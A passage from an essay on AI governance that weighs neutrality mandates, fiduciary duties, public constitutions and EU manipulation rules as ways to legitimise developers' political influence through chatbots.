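### Developers as neutral parties

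Another view is that developers should be required to be politically neutral. The best argument for this is that many people treat an assistant as an impartial adviser, and OpenAI and Anthropic encourage this by promising balance. British broadcasting shows that a duty of impartiality can work without anyone having to approve each programme.

In July 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, so in practice the order is partly a disclosure rule.

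In December 2025, the White House budget office instructed agencies to write the principles into their contracts, obtain documents about how a model works and how people may use it, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. If an agency ends a contract because the company failed to comply, then under the order, the company is expected to pay for removing the model.

These rules cover only what the government buys, and the government, like any customer, may choose its supplier. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions. The rules could then affect the answers the model gives to people who have nothing to do with the government.

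The main objection is that the state decides what counts as neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, and lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. It gives no example of conservative dogma. A Democratic president could issue the same order with a different list, and developers would have to change their idea of neutrality after each election. If Congress imposed such a rule on all assistants, the Supreme Court's objection to Texas's law would apply.

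Stray and colleagues' method measures neutrality by how much each side approves of an answer, which would avoid the need for an official definition. Someone would still have to choose the issues and divide people into sides. An answer could also win equal approval because it misinformed both sides equally. The method would be useful for comparing how assistants answer questions about the death penalty, but a poor basis for fining a company over what its assistant says about climate change.

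### Developers as professionals

A doctor's patients can't easily check her advice, so they need her to be competent, keep their secrets and put their interests first. Users depend similarly on an assistant when they ask about a rash, a contract or a candidate. This dependence is the best argument for holding developers to a professional's duties. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for online companies, which he calls information fiduciaries because people trust them with their data. For political questions, a civil servant may be a better model than a doctor, since British civil servants must advise ministers of any party honestly and impartially.

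Such duties would address most of the problems with private conversation. An assistant that owed its user loyalty couldn't secretly sell her a book or use her loneliness to keep her subscribed. Some of this needs no new profession, since consumer law already covers much dishonest or dangerous conduct. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, making many of the same claims that Meta had recently settled (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI has argued in the Florida shooting cases that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agree, product safety law will protect users less, and the case for professional duties will be stronger.

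Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, object to Balkin's proposal because a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. A company that earns money by selling its users' attention can't be loyal to both its shareholders and its users. This is a serious problem for a free assistant with advertisements, though less serious for one that users pay for.

The main objection in politics is that people disagree about what good service would be. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, but a voter who asks about immigration has no equivalent goal that an adviser could pursue without taking a side. Loyalty to her might even lead an assistant to tell her what she wants to hear. Civil servants' impartiality is acceptable partly because they serve ministers who answer to Parliament. An assistant serves a company, which further weakens the comparison with civil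 servants. Doctors also need a licence to practise, so people who want developers to behave like professionals have to explain who would admit them to the profession and who could expel them.

### Developers under public authority

The most demanding view is that developers need public authorisation. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) provides a philosophical basis for it from the republican tradition, which holds that people are unfree when they live under someone's uncontrolled power, even if that person treats them well. Maas argues that developers dominate people in this sense because they make the important decisions, their systems are hard to hold to account, and society gives those affected few ways to challenge them. Maas focuses on AI in core sectors such as healthcare, where people often can't refuse it. A voter who can replace ChatGPT with Gemini in a minute is much less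 dominated than a patient whose hospital uses only one system.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the most detailed proposal in *Public Constitutional AI*, where he argues that citizens should help to draft a constitution for AI through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. The law would require or strongly encourage developers to train every frontier model in the country on this constitution. Abiri's best argument is that good procedures inside a company can make its rules less arbitrary but can't justify letting the company write them. A public constitution would come from the community that lives under it, and citizens could read and debate it.

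Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment. It assumes that AI will dramatically change who holds power and that training on a constitution works. Both assumptions are uncertain for political persuasion, because few Americans were asking chatbots about the 2026 midterms and models often depart from the documents that describe how they should behave.

His proposal would also reduce the choice between assistants, a problem he would need to address. At present, a conservative who dislikes ChatGPT's answers on abortion can try Grok. If both companies had to train on the same constitution, their answers would probably become more alike, and an error in it would affect every assistant. Public authorship would then weaken two of the conditions that excuse private persuasion, which are that rivals offer alternatives and that control is dispersed. The constitution could require companies to offer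 different viewpoints, but a majority would still decide which ones were acceptable. That is close to licensing opinion, and people are unwilling to demand authorisation from newspapers because they object to such licensing.

Companies have tried gentler forms of public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's. A small model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and was about as capable. But the researchers left out statements that divided the two main groups of participants, such as those about whether to put individual liberty before the common good, even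 though people most want to know who decides such questions.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it also asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, compared their judgments with its Model Spec, and adopted some changes.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that programmes that a company controls will disperse power. The company chooses the participants and the questions, and decides which recommendations are feasible. In a majority vote, participants can also overlook a threat that affects only a minority. The criticism about company control applies to both trials, because neither obliged the company to obey the public.

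Cohen and Suzor would rather give people better ways to challenge decisions. This requires groups that can organise, institutions that can check the company, and information the company doesn't control. With these in place, Tisza's supporters could have taken the evidence that ChatGPT overlooked their party to an independent body and received a public answer. Abiri now also includes a right to challenge decisions among his principles for regulating AI. Such a right seems more promising than a single constitution because it checks each company without making all of them say the same thing. It lets outsiders make a company reconsider, though it doesn't give the company a mandate.

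### Europe's rules on manipulation

The European Union has gone further than most governments in regulating AI persuasion, but its rules don't address who authorised that persuasion. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban would cover a chatbot that manipulated someone into taking out a ruinous loan, but it's less clear whether it would cover one that manipulated them into changing their vote, because voting for a different party isn't obviously a harm.

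The Act also makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always consider. The code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It particularly emphasises personalised targeting and long conversations in which people can't detect the influence.

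This definition combines scale, personalised conversation and opacity, much as critics of the parity argument do. But the resulting duty is to manage risk. A company has to test its model, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and report to the EU's AI Office, which has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The word "strategically" also suggests a plan, so a slant that a model picked up from its training data could fall outside the definition even if it changed more votes than a deliberate campaign.

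### Matching remedies to features

| Feature | Remedy | Does it involve authorisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | More testing and risk assessment for larger developers | No |
| Difficulty of avoiding | Portable user histories and human alternatives | Only for captive audiences |
| Personalised conversation | A duty of loyalty and a ban on exploiting weaknesses | No |
| Opacity | Disclosure of instructions and independent tests of the consumer product | No |
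| Control from a single point | A second approver and a public record of changes | No |
| No competing voices | Links to advocates, quotations from them, and limits on mergers | No |

Each of the four views fits part of this list well. A professional's duty of loyalty suits private conversation, and a publisher's freedom protects the variety of voices. Neutrality suits an assistant that a public body provides, for the same reason it suits a teacher. Public authority is necessary when people can't refuse the assistant, and a school board that already approves textbooks could supply that authority.

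Even a developer that accepted every remedy in the table would still choose its assistant's answer about the death penalty. Whether that choice needs a public mandate depends on how many other answers people can easily get. If OpenAI tried to buy Google's assistant, competition authorities could block the sale and preserve an alternative for users without deciding what either assistant should say.
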